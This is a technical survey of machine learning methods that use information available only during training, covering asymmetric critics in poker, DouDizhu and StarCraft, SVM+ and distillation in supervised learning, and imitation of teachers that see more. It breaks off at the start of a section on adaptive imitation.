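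Most algorithms use the advantage, Q(h, s, a) − V(h, s), where V(h, s) is the actor's average result from that position. Subtracting V changes nothing on average, because it doesn't depend on the action chosen, and

Σ over a of π(a | h) × ∇ log π(a | h) = ∇ [ Σ over a of π(a | h) ] = ∇ 1 = 0

The proof assumes exact values, but a trained critic makes errors. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts et al., 2025) shows that, in the paper's setting, the typical error in the advantage is at most twice that of the critic.

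### Why the critic also needs the player's history

Early asymmetric methods gave the critic only the true state, which Baisero and Amato showed can bias the gradient. The agent's future results depend on what it has found out, and the true state may not record that.

Schofield and Thielscher's bomb game illustrates the problem. An agent that asks which wire is armed scores 90, while one that guesses scores 100 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the agent asks half the time and otherwise guesses at random. It then averages 90 when it asks, 50 when it guesses, and 70 overall.

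A critic whose only input is which wire is armed estimates 70 whether or not the agent asked. Training algorithms often judge a move by the critic's next estimate instead of the game's final result. That estimate is the same after asking as after waiting, so training doesn't make asking more likely. A critic that also receives the agent's history estimates 90 after asking and 50 after waiting, so asking scores +20 and waiting scores −20.

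In Baisero and Amato's terms, the average of the state-only value over the hidden states differs from the value of the history (70 against 90 for an agent that asked). They also prove that the value of a state alone is often not even well defined, which is a more basic problem. Calculating it requires the probability of each possible history, of any length, given the state, and in general no such probability exists. Training still runs, but the critic's target shifts as the training data change. They add that the effect need not be catastrophic and probably depends on how much information the agent must gather and remember.

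This may be why the problem went unnoticed. The best-known early method, which Pinto and colleagues designed for robots that work from camera images, used a state-only critic and performed well. Baisero and Amato point out that each image in those tests showed practically the whole workspace, so little was hidden. Their own tests included a maze where the agent must find a coloured beacon to learn which exit is correct. In tests where a lot was hidden, a critic that saw both the history and the state led to better policies, faster learning, or both than a critic that saw only the state or only the history.

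Card games usually avoid this bias, provided the state is complete. A simulator that records every deal and every move also records what each player has seen, so the state includes the players' histories. Fan and Farina define states this way. If the critic instead sees both hands but not the betting, the bias returns, because the critic assigns the same value to a pair of hands whether or not the player faces a bet.

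### A lucky call and a sound bluff

An unbiased gradient is right on average, but single updates can be wrong. In Kuhn poker, suppose the first player holds Q, has checked, and now faces a bet. Both players follow the equilibrium in which the first player always opens with a check, so the second player holds J one time in four and the first player calls one time in three. Calling and folding are equally good here, so both should score 0. The table shows how a perfect critic that sees both hands would score them:

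| Second player's card | Probability | Critic's estimate before the choice | Score for calling | Score for folding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 1/4 | 0 | +2 | −1 |
| K | 3/4 | −4/3 | −2/3 | +1/3 |
| Average | | −1 | 0 | 0 |

A call against a bluffing J gets a large reward, and the same call against K gets a small penalty. There are three kings for every jack in training, so the scores cancel. The actor can't learn to call only against J, because none of its inputs distinguish the two cases.

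Bluffs work the same way. When the second player holds J after a check, the first player is equally likely to hold Q or K. The critic scores a bluff at −2/3 against K and +2/3 against Q, so half of all sound bluffs lead to updates that discourage bluffing.

This noise makes small improvements hard to detect. Suppose the first player starts folding Q 70% of the time instead of two-thirds of the time. Bluffing is then worth 0.05 more per hand than checking. The critic scores a bluff at +0.73 against Q and −0.67 against K, which averages +0.03. It takes about 440 bluffs for the standard error to shrink to the size of that average.

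How much noise the full view adds depends on which critic it is compared with. A perfect honest critic that estimated the average value of each action would always score both the call and the fold at 0, with no noise. But many systems use a critic that estimates only the value of the position, and compare that estimate with the actual result of the hand. With an honest critic of this kind, the call with Q scores +3 against J and −1 against K, the fold scores 0, and the average squared score is 1. With the full-state critic the average is 2/3, because that critic already allows for the opponent's card. The fold's score becomes noisier, but the call's becomes less noisy. Ebi and colleagues use the law of total variance to show that extra information can never increase the average spread of results around their expected value.

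In larger games the averaging is less direct. Fan and Farina put the number of information sets in DouDizhu at 10⁵³ or more, with an average of 10²³ hidden states in each. Training will almost never reach the same information set twice, so the scores can average out only if the actor's network treats similar positions alike. Cai and colleagues proposed in 2024 a critic that averages its estimates over the player's belief about the hidden cards. This would remove the noise from those cards, but it requires having that belief.

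### When the extra view should help

Unbiasedness means that the hidden information does no harm on average, but it doesn't guarantee a benefit. Lambrechts and colleagues study the benefit in a simplified setting where the agent compresses its history into a fixed summary and the critic is linear. They bound how far the learned policy can be from the best one after a given amount of training. If the critic sees only the summary, the bound includes errors from aliasing, where the summary fails to distinguish situations that lead to different results. If the critic also sees the hidden information, the bound no longer includes those errors.

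In Kuhn poker, an agent whose summary kept its card but forgot whether the opponent had bet would suffer from aliasing. A critic limited to the same summary would give one estimate for two quite different positions, while a full-state critic would give each its own estimate. The result favours asymmetric critics most where the agent's memory is poor. But it compares guarantees, and a better guarantee doesn't necessarily mean faster learning in a particular game.

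Ebi and colleagues prove that the critic can see any signal that depends on the state, instead of the full state, and the gradient stays unbiased as long as the critic also sees the player's history. In poker, the signal could be one of the opponent's two hole cards, or even the move that an oracle would choose. The critic can use the oracle's move to help judge how good the position is, and the actor never has to copy a move that it couldn't have found itself.

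Since every such signal is allowed, designers need a way to choose. Ebi and colleagues propose two tests. The first, run before training, checks whether a signal is statistically related to the part of the results that the history doesn't explain. The second, run after training, measures whether the signal improved the critic's predictions. In their experiments, well-chosen partial signals matched or beat the full state. This is most useful in physical tasks, where measuring the full state may be impossible.

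### StarCraft II

The largest published effect of giving the critic extra information comes from AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the strategy game StarCraft II. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units, and a game involves thousands of actions over about ten minutes. The actor used only what a player can observe, but during training the value function also used the opponent's observations. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues say in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that they did this to reduce variance.

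They tested this choice in a simplified setup with one map, one matchup and 10 billion training steps. Each agent learned to beat a fixed set of opponents:

| Value function | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Sees both players' information | 82% |
| Sees only the agent's own | 22% |

Changing what the critic could see had a larger effect than removing two refinements of the learning rule from the same setup, which lowered the win rate from 82% to 49%.

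The fixed opponents made the comparison cleaner, because nothing else changed while the agent learned. But a high win rate against them shows that the agent learned quickly, not that it is hard to exploit. The full AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players, but Vinyals and colleagues did not enter a version whose value function lacked the hidden information, so we don't know how much that information contributed to the result.

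### DouDizhu

DouDizhu has become the main test of such critics in card games, but *DouZero* (Zha, Xie and colleagues, 2021) has no separate critic and uses no hidden information. It trains a network to predict the final result of each legal move from the player's own hand, the cards played so far and the combined set of cards left in the other two players' hands. Any player can work out that combined set from the first two.

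In PerfectDou (Yang et al., 2022), the critic sees all three players' hands, but the actor sees only its own. Zhang and colleagues call this approach "Perfect-Training-Imperfect-Execution". Yang and colleagues call it perfect information distillation, although no student copies a teacher. Training also uses the hidden cards to calculate an extra reward, based on the fewest turns each player needs to empty their hand.

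Zha and colleagues also established the usual test, in which one program plays the landlord and the other plays both peasants, and then they swap sides and replay the same deal. This cancels much of the luck. In the scoring that Fan and Farina use, the landlord wins or loses 2 points and each peasant 1, and each bomb (four of a kind, or both jokers) doubles the stakes. PerfectDou beat DouZero by 0.141 points per deal in their tests, with about a quarter as many training steps. The two programs also differ in their learning algorithms, inputs and rewards, so the margin can't be attributed to the critic alone.

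Fan and Farina's own method, Variance-Reduced Policy Optimization (VRPO), keeps the full-state critic and removes another source of noise. When the second player bluffs with J against Q in Kuhn poker, the result also depends on whether the first player happens to call. Standard methods correct their score for the bluff with every later surprise in the game, where a surprise is

r + V(s′) − V(s)

Here s is a later state, r is the reward for the move made there, and s′ is the state that follows. The surprise is +1 if the first player folds and −2 if the first player calls. Both are luck, since the opponent was choosing at random. In games without hidden information, this noise shrinks as play improves because good players settle on one move, but equilibrium players in poker keep randomizing.

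VRPO's critic estimates the value of each possible move, and the method uses

r + V(s′) − Q(s, a)

where a is the move actually made. If the critic is accurate, a fold that wins 1 has an estimated value of 1, so the surprise is zero, and likewise for the call. This removes the luck of the opponent's reply but keeps the luck of the hidden card. Even a perfect VRPO critic scores the bluff at +2/3 against Q and −2/3 against K.

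The extra computation adds 4% to 9% to training time. Fan and Farina trained for 55 hours on four graphics processors, using about as many steps as PerfectDou, and VRPO overtook PerfectDou after 40% of that. The table gives average winnings per deal, including two later programs that build on the same work:

| Program | Against PerfectDou | Against DouZero | Duplicate deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| VRPO | +0.152 | +0.286 | 100,000 |
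| Ataraxos for DouDizhu, with search during play | +0.199 | +0.350 | 10,000 |
| Field-Time Transformer | +0.366 | +0.548 | 10,000 |

The standard errors are 0.004 for VRPO and about 0.016 for the others. Sokota and colleagues built the DouDizhu version of Ataraxos by adding search to a trained network, which is probably VRPO's because the two networks have identical scores against both older programs.

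The newest results, from 30 November 2026, are in *Field-Time Transformers* (Fan and Farina, 2026), which used VRPO to train a new kind of network that tracks each card rank separately through the game. Without any search, the network beat the searching version of Ataraxos by 0.194 points per deal. It was trained for about eight times as many steps as the original VRPO agent. Both agents had the same kind of critic, so the gains over the original come from the new network and the longer training.

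VRPO has done less well in two-player Texas hold'em. Over a million hands against Slumbot, a strong poker program, it won 0.033 big blinds per hand with an uncertainty of 0.019, which Fan and Farina say is not a decisive win. VRPO did not use search during play.

### Does the critic's view make the player harder to exploit?

The DouDizhu matches don't isolate the effect of letting the critic see hidden cards, since VRPO's critic and PerfectDou's both see all three hands. Fan and Farina also trained agents for three smaller games in which they could calculate exploitability exactly: 3 × 3 Dark Hex, 3 × 3 tic-tac-toe with hidden moves, and liar's dice with two five-sided dice per player. VRPO was more than 15% less exploitable than every baseline.

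Comparing two of the baselines gives a fairly direct test of how much it matters what the critic sees. Both use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. Independent PPO (IPPO) gives each player's critic only that player's information, while multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) uses a critic that sees everything. A setting called λ determines how much the updates rely on the critic. At λ = 0 they use only its estimate of the next position, and near 1 they rely mostly on what happened in the rest of the game.

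| Method | Critic sees | Dark Hex | Tic-tac-toe | Liar's dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO, λ = 0 | own information | 0.180 | 0.220 | 0.119 |
| MAPPO, λ = 0 | everything | 0.106 | 0.106 | 0.104 |
| VRPO, λ = 0 | everything | 0.080 | 0.090 | 0.092 |
| IPPO, λ = 0.95 | own information | 0.138 | 0.120 | 0.111 |
| MAPPO, λ = 0.95 | everything | 0.125 | 0.117 | 0.117 |
| VRPO, λ = 0.95 | everything | 0.079 | 0.090 | 0.092 |

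Lower numbers are better. At λ = 0, giving the critic the full view cuts exploitability by 41% in Dark Hex, 52% in tic-tac-toe and 13% in liar's dice. At λ = 0.95, the setting that Fan and Farina use, the difference between IPPO and MAPPO is close to the noise between training runs, and IPPO, whose critic sees only what the agent sees, did slightly better in liar's dice. The full view evidently helps more when the updates depend more on the critic. That may also help explain AlphaStar's large gain, since a StarCraft game is so long that its final result is weak evidence about any single action.

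Both VRPO's and MAPPO's critics see everything, so VRPO's lead over MAPPO comes from how it calculates the updates. The lead also depends on tuning. Fan and Farina varied the penalty on predictable play, and with each method at its best setting, VRPO beat the best baseline by 9% in Dark Hex, 14% in tic-tac-toe and 3% in liar's dice. With a fifth of its usual penalty, VRPO was more exploitable than every baseline in all three games.

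### A Stratego program with an honest critic

Ataraxos reached superhuman strength in Stratego without a privileged critic. A single network proposes moves and predicts the result of the game, using only what the player to move can observe. Because the policy and value estimate share this network, giving the value estimate the opponent's hidden pieces would also reveal them to the policy. Sokota and colleagues used the true positions of the hidden pieces only to train a separate belief network.

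The honest value estimate is also useful after training. Before each move, Ataraxos samples arrangements of the hidden pieces, plays each candidate move forward 40 moves from those arrangements, and uses the value estimate to judge the resulting positions. The DouDizhu version doesn't need an estimate because its search plays each sampled game to the end.

Sokota and colleagues removed several parts of the Stratego system to measure their effects, but did not test a version with a full-state critic. Such a critic might have made training even cheaper, or it might have added noise because the game has so many possible arrangements of pieces.

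## Learning using privileged information in supervised learning

A full-state critic uses the hidden cards to help train the actor, but the finished player doesn't use the critic. Supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples labelled with the right answer, such as medical images that doctors have marked as cancerous or healthy, can also use extra information that is available only during training. Vapnik and Vashist named this approach learning using privileged information in *A new learning paradigm* (2009), and researchers still use that name. Vapnik had earlier called it learning using hidden information.

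### Examples with a third part

An ordinary training example is a pair (x, y), where x is the input and y is the right answer. In this framework each example is a triplet (x, x∗, y), and the learner sees x∗ only during training. Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, give the example of predicting how a patient will be doing three weeks after surgery:

- x is what the doctors know before the operation.
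- x∗ records what happened during and soon after it, such as complications.
- y is the patient's condition after three weeks.

Hospital records contain x∗ for past patients, but a rule for advising new patients before surgery can't use it, so the goal is still to find a rule f(x) that makes as few mistakes as possible on new cases. The triplets are independent draws from one fixed distribution.

x∗ can also be a comment from a teacher. A pathologist who examines a biopsy image might write that one type of cell is spreading aggressively among another. Vapnik and Izmailov think that such explanations are one reason why people need far fewer examples than machines do.

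### Support vector machines and slack

The first method for using x∗, called SVM+, extends the support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for sorting examples into two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. In its simplest form, an SVM gives each input the score

f(x) = w · x + b

where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The sign of the score decides the class. If some choice of w and b sorts every training example correctly, the SVM picks the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes. It does this by making the weights as small as possible while every example satisfies yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1.

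Real data usually overlap, so the SVM allows each example i some slack ξᵢ, which is the amount by which it may miss that target. It minimizes

½|w|² + C × (sum of all ξᵢ), subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

The setting C determines how heavily slack counts. An example with a slack above 1 is on the wrong side of the boundary.

Slack takes a lot of data to learn, because every example has its own slack value. With 1,000 past patients and 20 facts about each, an SVM has to estimate 20 weights, one constant and 1,000 slacks from only 1,000 examples.

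SVM+ uses x∗ to predict the slacks. *Learning to Transfer Privileged Information* (2014) describes the linear version, which works as follows:

1. Replace each separate ξᵢ with the formula w∗ · xᵢ∗ + b∗, using a single set of weights w∗ and a single constant b∗ for all the examples.
2. Choose w, b, w∗ and b∗ together, by minimizing ½(|w|² + γ|w∗|²) + C × (sum of all w∗ · xᵢ∗ + b∗) under the same constraints as before. The setting γ limits how large w∗ may become.
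3. Discard w∗ and b∗, and keep f(x).

If the hospital recorded five facts about each operation, SVM+ estimates 27 numbers instead of 1,021. Suppose a patient who looked healthy beforehand did badly because of an infection during surgery. An ordinary SVM might bend its boundary to fit this patient, but SVM+ can learn that infections go with large slacks, so it can keep the boundary unchanged.

The full-state critic does something similar when it recognizes that a sound call in poker lost only because the opponent held a king.

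### From 1/√n to 1/n

Statistical learning theory gives upper bounds on how often a learned rule will be wrong on new cases. If some allowed rule fits all n training examples perfectly, the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. Otherwise, the gap between the rule's training error and the bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. Vapnik and Izmailov say the same guarantee takes 320 examples in the first case and 100,000 in the second. They suspect that the slower rate comes from having to estimate the slacks.

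To support this, they show that if a teacher could supply the slacks of the best possible rule, the bound would shrink as 1/n even with overlapping classes. No real teacher knows those numbers, and SVM+ has to estimate them from x∗. The guarantee for a rule learned that way has two parts:

error ≤ (how often the slack formula expects trouble) + (a term that shrinks as 1/n)

The first part must also approach its best value, which it does at the slow rate of 1/√n in standard situations. The fast rate therefore requires an x∗ from which the program can learn the slacks unusually quickly. Vapnik and Izmailov do not prove that such an x∗ is available in practice, but guess that "a really Intelligent Teacher can indeed do that".

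Pechyony and Vapnik (2010), in *On the Theory of Learnining with Privileged Information*, derived conditions under which a more general algorithm learns fast. According to *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM* (2023), the original result applies when the rules that take x∗ as input form a low-dimensional class. This might hold if x∗ is five facts about an operation, but probably not if it is a complete video of the operation.

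### Similarity control and knowledge transfer

Vapnik and Izmailov describe two ways in which x∗ can help. They call the one in SVM+ similarity control. An SVM's finished rule can also be written as

f(x) = sum over i of [ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) ] + b

K measures how similar two inputs are, and αᵢ is the influence of training example i. In an ordinary SVM, the influences depend on the labels and on how similar the training inputs are. In SVM+ they also depend on how similar the teacher's comments are. For example, SVM+ can take into account that two biopsy images look alike but the pathologist's reports on them differ.

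x∗ affects only the influences and the constant b, and the finished rule compares a new x with the old ones. Lapin, Hein and Schiele (2013), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, proved that an SVM with a suitable weight on each training example can always reproduce the SVM+ solution, while the reverse is not true. So a designer who has another way to judge which examples deserve more weight can do without x∗.

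Knowledge transfer instead tries to rebuild the teacher's rule from x:

1. Train a rule on the pairs (x∗, y).
2. Break it into a small number of parts, each of which measures how closely x∗ resembles some typical description.
3. For each part, learn to predict its value from x.
4. Combine the predicted parts into a rule that reads only x.

Learning with privileged information should work when the teacher's language is simple and the input x is complicated. Pixels can represent any picture, while a pathologist's vocabulary covers only tissue, so a rule in that vocabulary takes fewer examples to learn.

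Vapnik and Izmailov add that a rule based on x∗ can't beat the best possible rule based on x, because all the information in x∗ comes from x. This holds when x∗ is a report written by someone looking at the image, but not when x∗ describes complications during surgery or an opponent's hand in poker, because x doesn't contain that information. In those cases, step 3 can only predict an average over the possibilities, which in poker is the player's belief about the hidden card.

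### Generalized distillation

Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, replaced the SVM with any kind of model. Their method trains a teacher on x∗ and has a student learn from the teacher's predictions:

1. Train a teacher fₜ to predict y from x∗.
2. For each example, turn the teacher's scores into probabilities, sᵢ = σ(fₜ(xᵢ∗)/T). Here σ converts scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and a higher temperature T makes them less extreme.
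3. Train a student f that sees only x, by minimizing the average of

(1 − λ) × ℓ(yᵢ, σ(f(xᵢ))) + λ × ℓ(sᵢ, σ(f(xᵢ)))

The loss ℓ measures how far the student's probabilities are from a target. At λ = 0 the student learns only from the true labels, and at λ = 1 only from the teacher.

They argue that probabilities such as 70% cancerous give a student more information than a bare label, so it should learn faster. Their formal argument assumes that the teacher learns at the fast rate. The benefit depends on the student learning from the teacher at a rate faster than 1/√n, which they consider likely but do not prove.

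They tested the method on artificial data with 50 input features and 200 training examples, repeated 100 times. The table shows accuracy on 10,000 new examples:

| What x∗ contained | Teacher, using x∗ | Student trained without x∗ | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact distance to the true boundary, when the labels are noisy | 96% | 88% | 95% |
| The inputs without the noise that the student sees | 90% | 68% | 70% |
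| The 3 of 50 features that matter | 98% | 89% | 97% |
| The 3 features that matter, different for each example | 96% | 55% | 56% |

In the first row, noise flips about 4.5% of the labels, so the distilled student did about as well as any rule could. It succeeded because it could learn the distance, which is a simple function of x. In the second row, x doesn't contain the information the teacher has, and the two-point gain was not statistically significant. The fourth row shows that a good teacher isn't enough if the student's model is too simple to express what the teacher does.

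### Where the gains come from

Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024) reran several of these experiments in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information* and found that some of the gains had causes other than x∗.

One cause of the distilled student's advantage was too little data or training. In the noisy-label experiment, the student without x∗ rose from 87% with 200 examples to 95% with 2,000, where it matched the distilled student. In an experiment on handwritten digits, the teacher saw sharp images and the student saw blurry ones. The distilled student had an advantage after 50 passes through the data, but it soon vanished with more passes. The distilled student also depended on a teacher that had needed 50 passes of its own.

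These results don't seriously undermine the theory, which predicts faster learning, not a better final rule. But they mean that the privileged information x∗ matters little when data are plentiful.

Lopez-Paz and colleagues mistakenly reported that distillation helped to predict the forces at a robot arm's joints. Their code divided the teacher's predictions by the temperature, which pushed them towards zero. When Provodin and colleagues replaced the teacher with one that always predicted zero, the student performed best.

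They also examined TRAM, the method in *Transfer and Marginalize* (2022). TRAM trains a network with two output branches, only one of which receives x∗. The branches share the layers that process x, and those layers are trained only through the branch with x∗. After training, the designers keep the branch without x∗. In an artificial test with noisy labels, TRAM learned faster than an ordinary network. But it did just as well when Provodin and colleagues replaced x∗ with zeros, so the gain came from the network's design.

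Finally, they compared the methods on four real datasets, each with tens or hundreds of thousands of examples. The first two rows score how well a method ranks cases, from 0 for chance to 100 for perfect, and the others show accuracy:

| Prediction task | Without x∗ | Distillation | TRAM | Teacher, using x and x∗ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a shopper buy? | 63.1 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 73.2 |
| Heart disease | 61.6 | 61.1 | 61.6 | 67.4 |
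| Hazardous asteroids | 90.3 | 90.3 | 90.3 | 91.4 |
| Smoking and drinking | 69.1 | 69.1 | 66.5 | 73.1 |

In every case the teacher did better with x∗, so x∗ was informative, but the students did not benefit. Provodin and colleagues didn't repeat these tests with small samples, where x∗ is most likely to help.

### Ranking products

*Toward Understanding Privileged Features Distillation in Learning-to-Rank* (Yang, Sanghavi and colleagues, 2022) reports better results on search rankings. A shop wants to show products that a customer will buy. A click on a product is strong evidence that the customer will buy it, but the shop learns about the click only after showing the ranking.

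Their teacher saw both x and x∗. To check that the gain came from x∗ and not from distillation itself, they also trained students with a teacher that saw only x. On three public datasets, the teacher with x∗ improved the student's ranking score by 9.5%, 3.7% and 4.5%, while the teacher that saw only x improved it by at most 1%. On two of the three datasets, students whose teacher saw only x∗, as in generalized distillation, did worse than students trained without a teacher.

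The gain needs both x∗ and unlabelled examples, which have no y. Yang and colleagues show why with a linear model:

y = w · x + v · x∗ + noise

Suppose x∗ is unrelated to x. For a student trained directly on y, all of v · x∗ is noise. A teacher that is given x∗ can separate out this term and then predict y for any number of unlabelled examples. The effect of x∗ averages out over these examples.

For example, suppose x and x∗ have 10 features each, and there are 100 labelled examples, with a variance of 225 from the noise and 385 from x∗. The student's expected squared error in estimating w is about 69 if it trains directly on y, and about 32 with a teacher and 900 unlabelled examples.

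Without unlabelled examples, the gain is zero in this model, because least-squares regression on x gives the same weights whether the targets are the teacher's predictions or the labels. A teacher that sees only x doesn't help either, because the student recovers the teacher's weights.

In the ranking data, fewer than one search in ten had a positive label, and Yang and colleagues treated the rest as unlabelled. Provodin and colleagues trained their student models with labels for every example, which may explain why they found no gain in a similar shopping task.

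They also found that a better teacher can make a worse student. On Amazon's search logs, a teacher given data on whether the customer had put the product in the cart scored 2.29 times as high as a model without x∗, and its student scored 1.073 times as high. A teacher given only click data scored 2.12 times as high, and its student 1.082 times. The difference between the students is small, but an experiment with artificial features showed the same pattern. If x∗ nearly determines y, the teacher reproduces even the random part of y, and the student gets little more than the original labels. *PG-SFT* (2026) notes more recent findings of the same kind, in work that extends to language models.

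### Wrong labels

Ortiz-Jimenez, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?*, studied image datasets in which people had mislabelled many of the pictures. Here x∗ describes the labelling, for example who labelled an image and how long it took. The table shows the accuracy of TRAM on correctly labelled test images for two sets of labels, CIFAR-10H and CIFAR-10N:

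| What x∗ contained | CIFAR-10H | CIFAR-10N |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | 55.0% | 80.6% |
| Real information about the labelling | 64.9% | 80.5% |
| The same, plus a random code for each image | 66.8% | 83.9% |
| The training label itself | 38.3% | 48.9% |
| The training label, only where it was wrong | 67.8% | 89.3% |

If the privileged information x∗ can account for a wrong label, the network has less need to distort its processing of the image to fit that label. But the network can ignore the images if x∗ reveals every label. Real information about the labelling helped on CIFAR-10H, which records it for each image, but not on CIFAR-10N, which gives only averages over batches.

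The random code contains no information about the picture or its label and only gives the network a convenient way to memorize mistakes. So part of TRAM's benefit does not come from information, as Provodin and colleagues suspected. The contents of x∗ also matter, because the results ranged from much worse than ordinary training to much better.

### Results from 2026

Bokov and colleagues distinguish how much x∗ could help if the final rule could use it from how much of that help remains when the rule must work without it. They estimate the first quantity from the training data alone, before fitting a model. In a test with eight data points from two overlapping clusters, x∗ revealed which cluster each point came from. Across different amounts of overlap, the estimate had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual gain on new data. Both of their tests were tiny, and removing x∗ did not reduce the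 gain in either, so they provide little evidence about the second quantity.

In *Toward Privileged Foundation Models*, Ding and Akoglu (2026) found a clearer benefit from privileged information at a larger scale. They trained networks to find outliers in data tables using up to millions of artificial tables, each produced by a known formula.

The designers know the formula during training, so an encoding of it can serve as x∗. A second network learns to guess the encoding from the table, and training gradually replaces the true encoding with the guess. After 700 passes through the training data, the main network did about as well on 57 real datasets as an ordinary network did after 1,050.

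This resembles the gradual withdrawal of hidden information in Suphx, except that predictions, rather than zeros, replace the missing input. Artificial tables also resemble simulated games, because the program that generates them has complete information about them.

SVM+ is still used. *Machine learning with minimal use of quantum computers* (2026) applies it to privileged information x∗ that a quantum computer calculates for the training examples, so the finished classifier can run without a quantum computer.

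### Why there is no input mismatch

Nearly all these methods produce a predictor that takes only x as input. After training, SVM+ discards its slack formula, distillation discards the teacher, and TRAM discards the branch that takes x∗. Ding and Akoglu keep an input for x∗ but train the network on the same estimates of x∗ that it will have when deployed.

This protects the deployed rule from input mismatch, but a badly chosen x∗ can still spoil training, as it did when x∗ contained the label.

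### What the framework leaves out of games

Bokov and colleagues explicitly assume that the distribution of x∗ given x doesn't depend on the learner, an assumption that other work on the framework usually leaves implicit. A patient's complications don't change because a program is learning to predict them, but in Kuhn poker the distribution of x∗ given x would depend on the learner.

Suppose the first player holds Q and faces a bet. Then x is the queen and the bet, and x∗ is the opponent's card. The distribution of x∗ given x depends on how often the opponent bluffs, and in self-play each update to the learner also changes how often the opponent bluffs.

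An agent's choices also determine which examples it gets, whereas a supervised learner is given its examples. In the bomb game, an agent that never asks which wire is armed never learns what it could do with the answer.

The framework also doesn't model an opponent, so it can't describe opponent mismatch. Suppose designers train a rule to predict whether calling with Q would win, using hands in which both players follow the equilibrium where the first player always opens with a check. The bettor holds K three times in four, so the most accurate rule always predicts a loss, and a player who follows it always folds Q. Against the opponents in the records, the player loses nothing by doing this, because calling and folding with Q are equally good. But an opponent who notices can bluff with every J, which raises the first player's average loss from 1/18 to 1/6 per hand.

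## Copying a teacher who can see more

Designers use distillation to train agents as well as predictors. The teacher learns from the full state of the simulator, and the student learns to choose the same actions from its own observations, so the student gets the same kinds of input in training and deployment. But the teacher's choices depend on the hidden information, so the student often can't tell why the teacher chose as it did.

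Researchers also call this method learning by cheating, after the title of a 2019 paper on self-driving cars by Dian Chen and colleagues. Their teacher saw the true layout of the road, while the student had to drive from camera images. The teacher could therefore learn to drive without interpreting images. The student still had to learn to interpret images, but because it copied the teacher, it didn't have to work out how to drive by trial and error.

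### The teacher's games or the student's

The simplest way to copy a teacher is behaviour cloning, which records the teacher's games and trains the student to predict its moves. However, one mistake by the student can lead to a position that the teacher never reached, where the student has learned nothing. A method called DAgger, short for data aggregation, avoids this:

1. The student plays, choosing its own moves from its own observations.
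2. At every position, the teacher looks at the full state and labels the move it would have made.
3. The student trains on all the labels collected so far, and then plays again.

Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, used simulated walking tasks lasting between 50 and 450 steps. The cloned student fell further behind the teacher as the tasks got longer, but this effect was weaker with DAgger.

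Cloning also has a problem specific to hidden information: the teacher's earlier moves can reveal what it saw. Suppose a teacher in the first seat of Kuhn poker sees both cards, bets when it has the better one and checks otherwise. Its opponent is the honest equilibrium player, who bluffs with J one time in three. The teacher checks with Q only when the opponent has K, so it always folds if the opponent then bets. A cloned student learns to do the same, but its own checks with Q don't depend on the opponent's card, so the bet it faces may be a bluff with J.

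With DAgger, the student also checks with Q when the opponent holds J. If the opponent then bluffs, the teacher's label is "call". A quarter of the bets come from J, so the student learns to call a quarter of the time. This is better than never calling, but equilibrium requires calling at least a third of the time.

### What a perfect student learns

The quarter in this example follows from a general result. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) proved in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* that a student with unlimited data and a perfect network learns the teacher's policy averaged over everything the student can't see. They call the difference between the teacher's and student's policies the imitation gap, and people also use the term for the resulting drop in the student's performance.

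Write o for the student's observation, h for the hidden state, and b(h) for how often h occurs together with o in the training data. The proof takes three steps:

1. Training minimizes the cross-entropy between the teacher's policy π_T and the student's policy π_S. In one hidden state this is −Σ over a of π_T(a | o, h) × log π_S(a | o).
2. The student must use the same probabilities in every hidden state it can't tell apart. The average loss is therefore −Σ over a of π̄(a | o) × log π_S(a | o), where π̄ is the teacher's policy averaged over h with the weights b(h).
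3. By a standard result called Gibbs' inequality, this is smallest when π_S equals π̄.

Designers get the same average by filling in a missing card with every possible value. If J and K are equally likely and the teacher calls only against J, a student that calls with probability c has an average loss of −½ log c − ½ log(1 − c). The loss is lowest at c = ½, and more training can't reduce it further.

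The average can be far from good play. In another example from Weihs and colleagues, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. The student sees only a short distance, so it copies "left" half the time and "right" half the time, wandering at random until it can see an end. Suppose each end is 10 steps away and the student can see 1 step ahead. The teacher needs 10 steps, and the student needs 91 on average. A sensible player with the same view as the student would pick an end, walk until it could see whether the goal was there, and turn back if it wasn't, which takes 19 steps on average.

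Weihs and colleagues tested a two-dimensional version by training students with teachers that could see different distances. Students learned to play almost perfectly when they could see exactly as far as their teachers. They did much worse when the teacher could see even slightly further, although the teachers that saw furthest did not always produce the worst students.

### The poisoned doors

Their main example is a choice between N doors, where N is at least 3:

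- The first door has a combination lock whose code is the same in every game. Opening it pays 1, and entering a wrong code pays 0.
- The other N − 1 doors are unlocked. One of them, chosen at random for each game, pays 2, and each of the rest pays −2.

The teacher knows which door pays 2 and opens it at once. The student sees the teacher open each unlocked door equally often, so it learns to pick one of them at random. Its expected return is

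[2 − 2(N − 2)] / (N − 1) = −2(N − 3)/(N − 1)

With 4 doors this is −2/3, and with 11 doors it is −1.6. A player who learned the code would earn 1 every time.

Learning from rewards after copying the teacher doesn't easily fix this. The student has learned never to choose the first door, so it would have to unlearn that and then find the code by luck. In the test, the code had 10 digits with three options each, so there were 59,049 possible codes, but the 300,000 training steps allowed only about 27,000 attempts.

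The actual results were close to the calculation. With four doors, the best pure imitation method scored −0.59. Ordinary reinforcement learning scored 0, which is what an agent earns by avoiding the unlocked doors and never finding the code.

### Trusting the teacher only where the student can follow

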